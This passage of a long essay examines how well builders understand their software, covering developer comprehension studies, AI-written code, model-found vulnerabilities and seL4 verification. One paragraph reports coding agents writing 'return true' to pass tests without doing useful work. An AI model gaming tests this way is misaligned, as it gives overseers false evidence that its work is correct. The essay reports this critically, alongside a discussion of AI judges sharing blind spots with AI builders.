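Other critics doubted that any perceptual sense could work on code. One square foot of a house wall is much like the next, so the eye can safely treat the whole wall as a single surface. But Brooks had argued that no two parts of a program are alike, and changing one bit can change everything a program does. A supporter replied that people summarise code all the time. A programmer who recognises a well-known method for finding prime numbers can remember what it does and forget the details. A critic answered that telling a correct version from a slightly faulty one still takes close inspection.

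Many of the properties people care about also have no short proof. A single input can show that a program crashes, but in general no short piece of evidence can show that it never will. Visual tasks such as finding edges are easier, because they take about the same small effort anywhere in a picture. Programmers can also write code so tangled that any reader, including the program itself, has to step through every branch.

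Supporters can reply that a self-inspecting program mainly needs to read code that its makers wrote to be readable. Yudkowsky likewise warns against a sense for code that handles every program equally well. This is a good answer for understanding code but a weak one for verifying it, because code written to be read, like Bentley's binary search, can still contain faults, and contestants have hidden malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. A sense suited to ordinary code would be most likely to miss faults in code that only looks ordinary.

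### One builder, the whole team, or everything

The claim that a program could know its code better than its makers can mean that the program would know more than any one builder, more than the whole team, or everything about itself.

A program could most easily know more than any single builder, because no one person knows more than a fraction of a very large system. Even Kulkarni, who set out to understand one, concentrated on a small part of it. A program could surpass any one builder by reading code as well as an ordinary programmer, but much faster and without forgetting. It would not need a special sense for code or any proofs about itself.

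A program would find it harder to know more than a whole team, because the team's members also know things that are not in the code. In Naur's example, group A knew why its compiler was structured as it was, and a compiler that could read all of its own code would not find all those reasons there. It could read the design documents or question its makers, but it would then be learning from the team. Hall argued in 2007 that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can also build one that works like the whole scientific community, which keeps learning after its individual members die. If he is right, enough copies of a program that matched one good builder might eventually match the team. Teams also lose knowledge when people leave. Once the last person who wrote an old payroll system has left, a program that understands even part of the code may know more about it than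 anyone at the company.

The program's advantages help much less when the goal is full understanding of itself. Schmidhuber wrote that a Gödel machine's "entire behavior is open to self-introspection", but he also described parts of its state that it cannot read and improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Memory is another limit. A program can usually store many copies of its own code, but its running state can fill the machine's whole memory. A machine with 8 gigabytes of memory cannot hold a complete copy of those 8 gigabytes alongside the software that examines it, unless much of the memory is empty or repetitive. The program could send the copy to a larger machine, but the copy would show only one of the states the program can reach, and full understanding has to cover all of them.

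## How much developers understand of the code they own

Researchers have only partly measured how much developers understand of their own code. They have interviewed developers, recorded them at work and tested them on short pieces of code, but they have rarely tested them on their own code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, checked an earlier survey of 95 experiments on understanding code and found none that had tested people on code they had written.

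### A fifth of the team

Levy and Feitelson asked 11 interviewees how many people in a development group understand its system well. The most common estimate was about 20 percent, mainly architects, technical leads and other senior staff, whether the group was a small team with one package or dozens of people with a whole system. In teams of up to four, the interviewees thought that two or more people might understand it well. One described a project whose teams each built features across the entire system, so most developers had seen all its parts, but said only about half could handle complicated system-wide problems. These figures are senior people's guesses about their colleagues, whose understanding was not tested.

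In these interviews, a good understanding of code means knowing its main parts, how data moves between them and why the designers arranged them that way, which falls well short of full understanding. Developers usually build it by getting an overview, then fixing a small bug or adding a small feature, and alternating between the two. They treat most other parts as black boxes, and several interviewees said they would rather not understand more than they have to. Some judge an outside library by its popularity or by who wrote it. One called unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, an "automation of understanding", because a developer can change unfamiliar code and run the tests to see whether anything broke. Others thought this was bad practice.

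Treating a part of a system as a black box can lead people to look for a problem in the wrong place. One interviewee described a tracking system that fell short of its requirements because another subsystem, which set the exposure, adjusted badly to changes in the light. A developer who understood the tracking code perfectly could have studied it at length without finding the problem.

Levy and Feitelson found that when a developer leaves, a project tends to lose something close to what Naur called the theory of a program. An interviewee who maintains open-source software said that no one knew parts of the code well anymore. People could still fix bugs there, but they no longer knew the thinking behind the code.

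In the later survey, 56 professionals with a median of 15 years' experience rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They agreed that people can use a well-designed component with little understanding of its insides (an average of 1.75). They agreed much less strongly that they learn only as much code as they need when fixing a defect (0.34), though Levy and Feitelson suspect some reluctance to admit this. They slightly disagreed that someone can be an excellent developer without a good understanding of the complete system (−0.35). Most respondents worked in Israel, and eight had also been interviewed, so the survey was not much of an independent check on the interviews.

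### Half the working day or more

Xia, Bao and colleagues studied 78 professionals at two IT companies in China for *Measuring program comprehension* (2018). They sorted the developers' activities into navigation, editing, comprehension and other work, and found that comprehension took about 58 percent of the time on average. The developers did much of it in web browsers and document editors.

Other papers put the share of time developers spend understanding code at up to 70 percent. Wyrich's *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) traces that number to recordings made inside the IDE, the program in which developers write and run their code. Understanding took 70 percent of the time, handling windows and menus 14 percent, editing 5 percent, navigation 4 percent, and activity outside the IDE the remaining 7 or 8 percent. The two figures differ partly because the researchers observed different things.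 A recording made inside the IDE does not show whether a developer who has switched to a browser is reading documentation or the news. Neither kind of recording shows what a developer who has stopped typing is thinking about, so both figures depend on the researchers' rules for classifying pauses and activities.

*Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) reports a median of 50 percent across 34 code changes, with wide variation between them, and notes that hard data on the question are scarce.

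Developers seem to spend at least half their time working out what code does. This suggests that they rebuild the understanding they need for each task rather than remember it. Xia and colleagues also found that senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on this than juniors, as one would expect if some of the understanding lasts. The figures don't measure how well developers end up understanding the code. A developer may spend a long time on comprehension because the code is bad or because the developer is thorough.

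### When one or two people leave

If a fifth of a team holds most of the knowledge, the project depends on those people staying. A project's truck factor is the number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before it was in serious trouble. In 2016 Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They used each project's history to identify each file's main authors, then removed the project's leading authors one at a time until more than half the files had no main author left. The truck factor was one or two in 65 percent of the projects.

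The researchers then asked the projects' developers about the results and got answers from 67 projects. In 84 percent of the usable answers, developers agreed at least partly that the people identified were the main authors, but only 53 percent agreed at least partly with the truck factor itself. File histories show who wrote the code, but a colleague who reviewed or debugged a file may know it better than an author who has forgotten it.

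### Why a complexity score is a poor guide

McCabe's cyclomatic complexity is the best-known attempt to calculate automatically how hard a program is to understand. It reflects the number of separate paths through a function. For a simple function, it is the number of decisions (each `if` or loop condition) plus one, so a function with three loops scores 4, the same as one with three `if` statements. But in an experiment that Levy and Feitelson cite, Ajami and colleagues timed people answering questions about short pieces of code and found loops harder to understand than `if` statements.

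Bentley's binary search shows another limit of the score. The Java version has one loop and two conditions, so it scores 4. The corrected version also scores 4, because the fix changes only the arithmetic on one line. Since the score counts only the loop and conditions, which readers found easy, it doesn't measure the arithmetic they all got wrong.

Some of the apparent success of such measures may come from method length. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study*, a paper for a 2026 conference, reports that the number of lines in a method correlates strongly with earlier measures of comprehension and may have distorted earlier results. If longer methods are harder to read and also score higher, a researcher can find a link between score and difficulty that is mostly due to length.

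Measures of how well readers understand code also have problems. According to *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), researchers mostly check whether people answer questions correctly, time them, or ask them to rate their own understanding. A typical question asks what a program prints for a given input, or what value a variable has at the end. Such questions are fair tests of local understanding, but they cannot show whether someone knows why a module exists or how changing it would affect the rest of the system.

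### Whether human teams still build it

Nearly all of this research concerns code that people typed. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell AI models and produced these figures themselves. The figures also don't measure how much people decided, since an engineer may have specified a function in detail and read the result closely, or may have typed one sentence and accepted 500 lines.

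In July 2026, one engineer supervised a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The port rewrote the existing program in another form and came to 535,496 lines in 11 days. At a line a minute, the engineer would need nearly 9,000 hours to read it once, or about four and a half years of full-time work. Keeping up with the port as it happened would have meant reading 34 lines a minute, day and night. Nobody could have supervised this port by reading all of it, even though a port is easier to check than new software because the old program shows what the new one should do.

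Some companies have stopped trying to understand their own code. StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to other companies' systems, announced in February 2026 that a team of three engineers was working under rules that barred people from writing or reviewing code. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, the engineers write specifications and test scenarios, and agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) do the rest.

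Human teams still decide what software is for and when to release it, even when they did not write all of its code. But the argument that builders must be able to understand their software because they wrote it does not apply to the code they didn't write. An OpenAI developer known as "roon" predicted that many programmers would soon give up on understanding the code they submit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy" on understanding their own*. He expected failures that would be harder to debug than usual but that people would eventually fix.

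### Finding planted faults

Oertel and colleagues tested how much people understand of code they have just produced with a language model. Thirty-five students, university staff and professional developers completed the study. The three small Java tasks were removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages to grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant did one task by hand and one with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The tasks and their order varied between participants. The researchers did not tell participants what came next, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard.

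They then planted four faults in each participant's own two programs, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Typical faults were a number off by one, a reversed condition or a plus sign turned into a minus. The participants had to find the faults by reading the code.

| | Code written by hand | Code written with the model | Code never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
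| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault (95% interval) | 32.5 s (27.0–39.3) | 41.6 s (34.4–50.1) | 87.2 s (72.2–105.2) |
| Marks that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for differences between tasks and people. People were about 22 percent faster per fault in code they had written by hand than in code they had written with the model, but the uncertainty runs from about 1 to 38 percent, so the true difference could be tiny. The gap between code written with the model and unseen code is much larger and more certain. Developers seem to understand code they have prompted for, checked and fitted into place better, at least on the same day, than code they have just inherited. This matters because developers own a lot of code that colleagues or predecessors wrote.

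Writing with the model took about 14 and a half minutes on average, and writing by hand nearly 25. The ten minutes saved far exceeded the extra half minute then spent searching for faults, but people also missed more of the faults. Participants who kept more of the model's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each fault. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One had been satisfied once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

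Memory probably explains part of the result. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the faults in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent for the model's code. The experiment does not show how large the gap would be after a month, when both memories had faded. Each task was also only a single method, and the chat model was small, with its reasoning mode turned off. A stronger model might write clearer code or leave people with even less to do.

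### More tests passed, the same understanding

*Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) studied people working on an existing system, as most programmers do. Fifteen graduate students each added two features to an unfamiliar 3,818-line part of a sports web application. They had 30 minutes for each feature and used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, only for the second. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the code, worth 15 points. One asked how the application would behave if somebody removed a certain block of code.

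With Copilot, the students finished the first step of the task in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, up from 4.2. Their average score on the questions went from 7.86 to 7.27 out of 15. Eight students did worse with Copilot and seven did better, and chance could easily produce such a result (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

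With only 15 people, the study could have missed a real change of a point or two in either direction, so it does not show that Copilot has no effect on understanding. Everyone also worked without Copilot first, so they knew the application better by the second round. That should have raised their scores on the questions, but Qiao and colleagues point out that it did not. Practice may still account for some of the extra tests they passed with Copilot.

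Among students using Copilot, those who passed more tests did not understand the code better. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.29) and not significant. The researchers call this a decoupling of performance from comprehension, though the claim that the two normally go together comes from earlier studies. When someone uses an assistant, working code may not show that they understand it, although teachers and managers often assume it does.

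The students' understanding was more closely related to how they worked. The higher-scoring half went back to look at the code after writing some of it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The lower-scoring half spent nearly three times as large a share of their session reading Copilot's replies. The experiment cannot show whether going back to the code helps people understand it or whether people who understand code find it more worthwhile to go back.

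Oertel and colleagues summarise other recent experiments, most of which had similar results. Shen and Tamkin tested 52 developers who were learning an unfamiliar library, and those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let the AI write the code. Balepur and colleagues found that students who built a website with a coding agent knew less about their own code than students who used a chatbot. Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 participants, found no major difference between working with AI and without it.

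### Whether anyone needs to read it

Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write for human readers, posted on 23 July 2026 that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote. He said this was the only way to benefit from their speed. He relied instead on tests and quality checks, and had "very high confidence" in the code that passed them. One check was mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them. Oertel and colleagues planted faults to see whether people would catch them. Martin has since retreated from this approach, according to Seemann (2026) in *Releasing AI-generated software*.

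Seemann, a programmer, first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then decided that this reaction was a reflex, because reading code had never been foolproof either. Code review is one of the better ways to find bugs, yet reviewers miss many. He thinks an automated process only has to do better than people and sees no inherent barrier to that, though he doesn't claim that anyone has achieved it. He also mentions the main weakness of testing, which is the test that nobody thought to write. Mutation testing helps only a little with this. It can show that the tests would fail if someone changed the midpoint line of a binary search, but the original line was the faulty one, and tests that use only short lists would pass with it.

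StrongDM ran into a crude version of the problem when some of its agents wrote `return true`, which passes any test expecting the answer "true" but does nothing useful. In response, the company wrote scenarios of how customers would use the software, hid them from the agents, and measured how often the software did what a customer needed. It also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira so that it could run thousands of these scenarios an hour.

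An AI model judges the results, however, and Stanford Law School objects that the builder and the inspector then share blind spots. Human testers are useful partly because they make different mistakes from the programmer. Suppose agents introduce 100 faults, and a tester normally catches 90 percent of faults. If the tester's oversights are unrelated to the agents' mistakes, about 10 faults remain. If the tester misses half of the faults of the kinds agents tend to introduce, 50 remain, and the tester's overall catch rate would not reveal the problem.

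People share blind spots too, as Bentley and Bloch did with binary search, so the objection is a matter of degree. Researchers could measure the overlap by planting faults in programs and comparing which ones different models and people miss. Until someone does this for the models a company uses, a high pass rate from a related model is weaker evidence than it looks.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) go further than Martin in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, proposing that agents no longer be made to write code in a form suited to people. They argue that programmers adopted modules and information hiding mainly because human working memory is small, and that these boundaries hide information that agents need. Their paper is a proposal and reports no measurements. They also concede that modules limit unintended interactions and make formal verification possible, which are good reasons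 to keep modules even if nobody reads the code.

Reading code also prepares people to repair it. Stanford Law School's article warns that when unread software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. Martin's side can reply that agents will often do the repairs, but someone has to step in when the agents get stuck, and Seemann expects courts to hold a person responsible for the release whoever wrote the code. The little evidence on how well that person would cope is discouraging. Qiao and colleagues report that Balepur's students gained no advantage from having built their code with an agent when they later had to extend it without help, and that Shen and Tamkin's developers fell furthest behind on the debugging questions.

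## What long-hidden flaws and machine readers show about builders' understanding

Experiments on developers usually last a few hours and use small pieces of code. Old vulnerabilities are evidence of what experts can miss in a program that many people depend on, even when they have had decades to read it. This evidence grew quickly in 2026, when language models began finding such flaws in large numbers.

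### Three flaws that reviewers missed

In 1998 the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, added code that lets a computer tell a sender which parts of a message have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing parts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in that code. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash machines over a network. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

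The flaw came from two mistakes, neither of which did any real harm alone. One could matter only if the same number was below one limit and above another, higher limit, which looks impossible but can happen when the code compares 32-bit numbers that wrap round, as they did in Bentley's binary search. The other mistake meant that nothing ruled this out. A reader who understood each part perfectly on its own could still have missed the flaw, because checking either part while trusting the rest would have revealed nothing serious.

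Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services use. People had fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that there are research papers on how to do it. The flaw goes back to 2003, when a programmer assumed that a certain count would stay small, as it does in ordinary video. The assumption became dangerous only in 2010, when somebody restructured the code. That person apparently didn't know how much depended on the old assumption, the sort of knowledge Naur thought a program's text could not pass on. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

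### Tests that run every line

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries. One was in CGIF, a library for writing GIF images. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that tests could have covered every line and branch of CGIF and still missed the flaw.

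Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Full branch coverage means that every decision in the program has gone each way at least once during testing. In an invented example, a shop's program counts a customer's orders if there are any, and otherwise sets the count to zero. Then, if a clerk has asked for the customer's average order, it divides the customer's total spending by the count. One test uses a customer with no orders and does not ask for the average. Another uses a customer with three orders and does ask. Together these tests run every line and take every branch, but the program still fails when a clerk asks for the average for a customer with no orders, because it divides by zero.

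Two tests can still give full coverage of a program with 20 such decisions in a row, even though there are 2^20, or about a million, routes through it.

A flaw can also depend on the order of operations. GIF files use LZW compression, which replaces repeated patterns with entries from a table it builds as it goes, so what the program does at one point depends on what it has already processed. Anthropic said that the CGIF flaw requires a very specific sequence of operations, and that triggering it takes an understanding of how LZW relates to the GIF format. Many fuzzers keep an input and vary it further when it reaches a line or branch that no earlier input reached. If every step toward a flaw uses code that has already run, this method can't detect that an input is getting closer to the flaw.

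Test coverage also doesn't measure which values a line has been run with. Searching a three-entry list runs the faulty midpoint line of Bentley's binary search, so a coverage tool counts that line as covered.

### What an old flaw proves

If a flaw lasts 27 years, nobody reported it in that time, though an attacker might have found it and kept quiet. The flaw also shows that the builders did not fully understand the program, since they would have been wrong about what it does with some inputs.

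A flaw can stay hidden for a long time in code that its builders are able to understand. Carlini and colleagues explain the OpenBSD flaw in a few paragraphs that an experienced programmer can probably follow in minutes. The builders could have understood it if they had thought to look at the right combination of conditions, but a program of that size has far more combinations than anyone can look at.

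The age of one flaw is also weak evidence that reviewers read the code carelessly. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws, and every year reviewers have a 10 percent chance of finding each one that remains. After 27 years they will have found about 942, and the other 58 will all be 27 years old. The discovery of one of those 58 might suggest careless reading, even though reviewers had already found 94 percent of the flaws.

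Anthropic's researchers found the OpenBSD flaw by running Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, telling each copy to concentrate on a different file. The runs cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Anthropic also advises companies to scan their code repeatedly, according to @IT's *「脆弱性の“発見”はもう民主化した」* (2026), a Japanese summary of its guidance, because the models can keep finding a few more vulnerabilities in a large program that has not changed. A reader who fully understood the code would not need to look again, so the models are better described as persistent and skilled searchers. Their persistence may explain much of their advantage over people.

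### How many of the findings are real

Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox in two weeks. Techzine reports that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, later found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview. The searches probably differed in effort as well as in the model, so the twelvefold difference does not measure how much better the newer model is. But most of the 271 were probably already in the browser when the earlier search ended, two versions before. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that fixing even a critical vulnerability reveals nothing about the ones that remain, and the Firefox figures fit this well.

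Neither Firefox figure can be given as a share of the browser's vulnerabilities, because nobody knows how many there are. Anthropic's scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects do have a known total, which is the number of possible vulnerabilities the models flagged before anyone checked them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the counts for May, and Anthropic (2026) publishes later counts on a dashboard.

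| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The confirmation rate is high, but the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most severe. As of May, nobody outside the company had reviewed the other 21,119. The scans had found about 20,900 real flaws if 90.8 percent of those were also real, but only about 12,300 if half were, and we can't tell from the review which total is closer.

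Anthropic also uses "confirmed" broadly. It counts a finding if an outside firm judges the bug to be real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers will probably never fix it.

The models' severity ratings are disputed as well. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had given the same rating as Claude in 89 percent of 198 reports. But Claude made large errors in two of Anthropic's own records, *ANT-2026-2NNMB24E · openssh* and *ANT-2026-T6EKK5DB · openssh*. It rated flaws in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, as critical, and the outside firm rated both low.

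Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the whole effort has disappointed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public ledger in which Anthropic lists findings it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November the ledger marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, 419 as withdrawn and only 217 as fixed. Of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic that had entries in the standard public catalogue, Garrity knew of only two that attackers had used.

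The count of 217 fixes is probably too low, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 on the same date. Even so, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. This may reflect their lack of time more than the quality of the reports. Anthropic is also short of time, and said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It had begun sending unchecked reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them.

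One of the projects that asked was curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. On 5 November its maintainers received 45 reports of vulnerabilities. VulnCheck cited an early count in which they had rejected 19 of 34 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and left nine undecided. Daniel Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives curl's verdict on all 45:

| Verdict | Reports |
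|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug but no vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 percent) described a real problem in the code, but only 11 percent described a vulnerability, far below Anthropic's 94 percent. An outside firm might have confirmed many of those 41, because Anthropic's definition includes real bugs that maintainers don't regard as security problems. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. The gap between the two rates therefore has less to do with whether the model reads code correctly than with whether the bugs it finds matter.

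Stenberg, curl's lead developer, noticed that the reports mostly concerned problems no user had run into. He said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial. These problems resemble the gentle errors that Hoare thought programmers should leave alone.

### What a clean scan leaves open

False alarms are easier to count than missed flaws. A scan of curl with Mythos Preview earlier in 2026 found one vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). By November, the project had confirmed 81 that year from all sources. Some of these came before the scan and some may be in newer code, but builders would still have been wrong to treat the scan as proof that curl had almost no vulnerabilities.

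The models may also do best on flaws that other tools can confirm. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on flaws that make a program read or write memory it should not, partly because a checking tool can detect these reliably. Opus 4.6 found 112 bugs that they reported to Mozilla, which confirmed them all. By Stenberg's count, a language that prevents memory errors would probably have avoided only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities. For many of the other 67, somebody would have to decide what curl should do before a tool could detect that it was doing something else.

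In principle, builders can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws and another finds 80, with 40 in common. The second search found 40 percent of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about 40 percent of all the flaws, for a total of about 200. The two searches together found 140, leaving about 60 undiscovered.

The overlap between two searches gives a good estimate of the remaining flaws only if the searches miss different things. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found many of the same bugs as Mythos Preview in the company's code. In November, Anthropic shortened the time it gives maintainers to fix serious flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*), partly because models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs. If two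 models tend to find the same kinds of flaw, their overlap will be too large and the estimate of what remains too small.

### Settings that cancel each other

A single bug is often a slip, and its author may have known what the code should do but mistyped something or forgotten one case. In October 2026 Rohlf published a study of a problem that bears more directly on whether builders understand how their own system behaves. In the study, Claude searched 25 open-source projects, totaling more than five million lines of code, for code that was unnecessarily exposed to outsiders and settings that weakened each other.

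The projects had more than 17,000 configuration options, 3,842 of which affected security, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Claude found 162 combinations of settings that a program accepted without an error or warning and whose combined effect was undocumented. Of these, 94 turned off a security control.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) describes security controls that stopped working because of another setting. In four unrelated projects, an administrator could block computers by name, but the block failed if another setting had turned off name lookup. In another project, one setting required every client to present a certificate proving its identity. A second setting, meant only to delay that check, removed it altogether, and this conflict had existed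 for 21 years.

Each of these settings could do what its author wanted when an administrator used it alone. But the builders apparently didn't know what the system did when both settings in a combination were on, and they would need to know that to understand it fully. They may have known about some of the combinations and never written them down. Still, it is hard to believe that they knowingly let 94 combinations switch off a protection without a warning, and the same oversight in four separate projects suggests that it is easy to make.

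Such ignorance is unsurprising because there are so many combinations. If the security options were spread evenly, each project would have about 154 of them, which form about 11,700 pairs, or about 290,000 pairs across all 25 projects. At ten minutes a pair, one person working full-time would need about 24 years to check them. Sampling would not help much, because even if all 162 problematic combinations were pairs, they would make up only about one pair in 1,800. Somebody who checked 100 pairs at random would most likely find nothing wrong.

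The study also tested whether builders know which parts of their code outsiders can reach. Eleven of the projects were meant to serve only logged-in users, and all eleven unintentionally exposed code to people who had not logged in. In OpenSSH, whose code experts have examined unusually closely, the exposed code included about 4,500 lines for an experimental method of signing messages. Outsiders could reach those lines even if an administrator had excluded the method, because the program processed a key before checking whether its type was allowed.

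OpenSSH's maintainers moved the check in version 10.5. Claude then found two gaps in the fix, and version 10.6 closed them. The maintainers were focused on one known problem and had patches from Anthropic, but their first fix was still incomplete.

Most of these findings are less serious than they may sound. The counts are Anthropic's own, and it said that the code exposed before login was not immediately exploitable by itself. The changes in OpenSSH are better evidence because its maintainers accepted and released them. Those changes reduced the code that outsiders can reach before logging in by about a fifth. If the 4,500 lines account for that fifth, about 18,000 lines remain, which one person could read in about 300 hours at a line a minute.

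Reducing the attack surface of old software applies the approach of Dijkstra and Wirth. Builders who can't understand everything can at least shrink the part they most need to understand. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who called this kind of reduction "the one thing that reliably works".

### Knowledge that is not in the code

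The one completely wrong report about curl recommended replacing a correct method with an inferior one, which would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. The maintainers recognized this because they knew what the code was for.

Missing context of this kind is common. According to @IT's summary of Anthropic's guidance, false alarms most often occur because a model doesn't understand a system's trust boundaries, the lines between the people and data that a program trusts and those it does not. Suppose a model finds that a program crashes when it reads a badly written settings file. Even if the code that reads the file is identical, the crash is a vulnerability when strangers can upload the file but not when only the machine's owner can edit it, because the owner could switch the program off anyway.

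Anthropic recommends giving the model design documents, the history of changes and records of past vulnerabilities before it starts. It also suggests having the model interview people who know the system well, since they can supply context missing from the code and documents. Naur's group B needed similar help from group A.

A good builder could often answer the model's question about the settings file in one sentence, but would hardly have worked through 290,000 pairs of settings to find the ones that turn off a security check. Machine readers are therefore most useful to teams that still know what their software is for. A team that has lost that knowledge will struggle to tell the five vulnerabilities from the other 40 reports.

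## How far proofs made by people have reached

When Parnas wrote about missile defence in 1985, the proofs he had seen covered programs well under 500 lines long. On 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof about an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can crash every other program on the machine.

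The team made the proof feasible by keeping the kernel, seL4, very small. It shares out memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and stops them from interfering with each other. File systems, networking and almost all the software that controls devices run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), who has worked on the kernel since the beginning, writes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

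### Three descriptions of one kernel

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle to connect three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each operation does. For example, it allows the kernel to choose any ready task to run next, or none. The executable specification adds that the kernel searches from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first ready task. The C code carries out the same search, using data layouts chosen for speed.

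The proof shows that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it does only what the one above allows. To prove this, the team defined which states of the two descriptions match. If the lower description is in state s and the upper one is in a matching state t, then whenever the lower one can move from s to s′, the upper one must be able to move from t to some t′ that matches s′. If the starting states match and every step keeps them matching, they always match. Dijkstra's proof of his remainder program used the same reasoning.

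The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification too. The proof also covers anything programs running on the kernel might do, including deliberate attacks, because the model lets them change any memory they can access.

Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel operation. The team proved more than 150. Some are simple, such as that only one special task is ever in the idle state. Others are used to show that a shortcut is safe. For example, the kernel must not reuse a block of memory while anything still refers to it. Searching all of memory for references would be slow, so the kernel makes one quick check, and a chain of invariants proves that this check is enough.

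The team also avoided the mistake in Bentley's proof of binary search, because even the abstract specification mostly uses numbers of limited size, such as 32-bit integers.

### What the proof cost and what it found

| | seL4 in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Lines of C | 8,700 |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 |
| Design, prototype and C code | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
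| Reusable proof tools, libraries and research | 9 person-years |
| Defects in the C code that use had revealed before its verification began in earnest | 16 |
| Further defects that verifying the C code revealed | 144 |

The proof has about 23 lines for each line of C (200,000 / 8,700). De Millo and colleagues had imagined about 67, so they overestimated the ratio by a factor of three but were right that proofs would be far longer than programs. The proof's line count includes general libraries that other projects could reuse. The ratio would be somewhat higher if it counted only the C code that the proof covers, since the team did not verify about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.

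Most of the 144 defects were simple. Programmers had mistyped something, misread the specification or forgotten to update one part of the code after changing another. In one place, the code tested for the wrong value when checking whether any device needed attention. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

The deeper errors had turned up earlier, when the team was proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one. During that proof, the team made about 500 changes to the two specifications, about half of which involved mistakes in the design or its algorithms. The executable specification came from a Haskell prototype that the team had already tested fairly well, and Klein and colleagues were surprised by how many typos the tests had missed.

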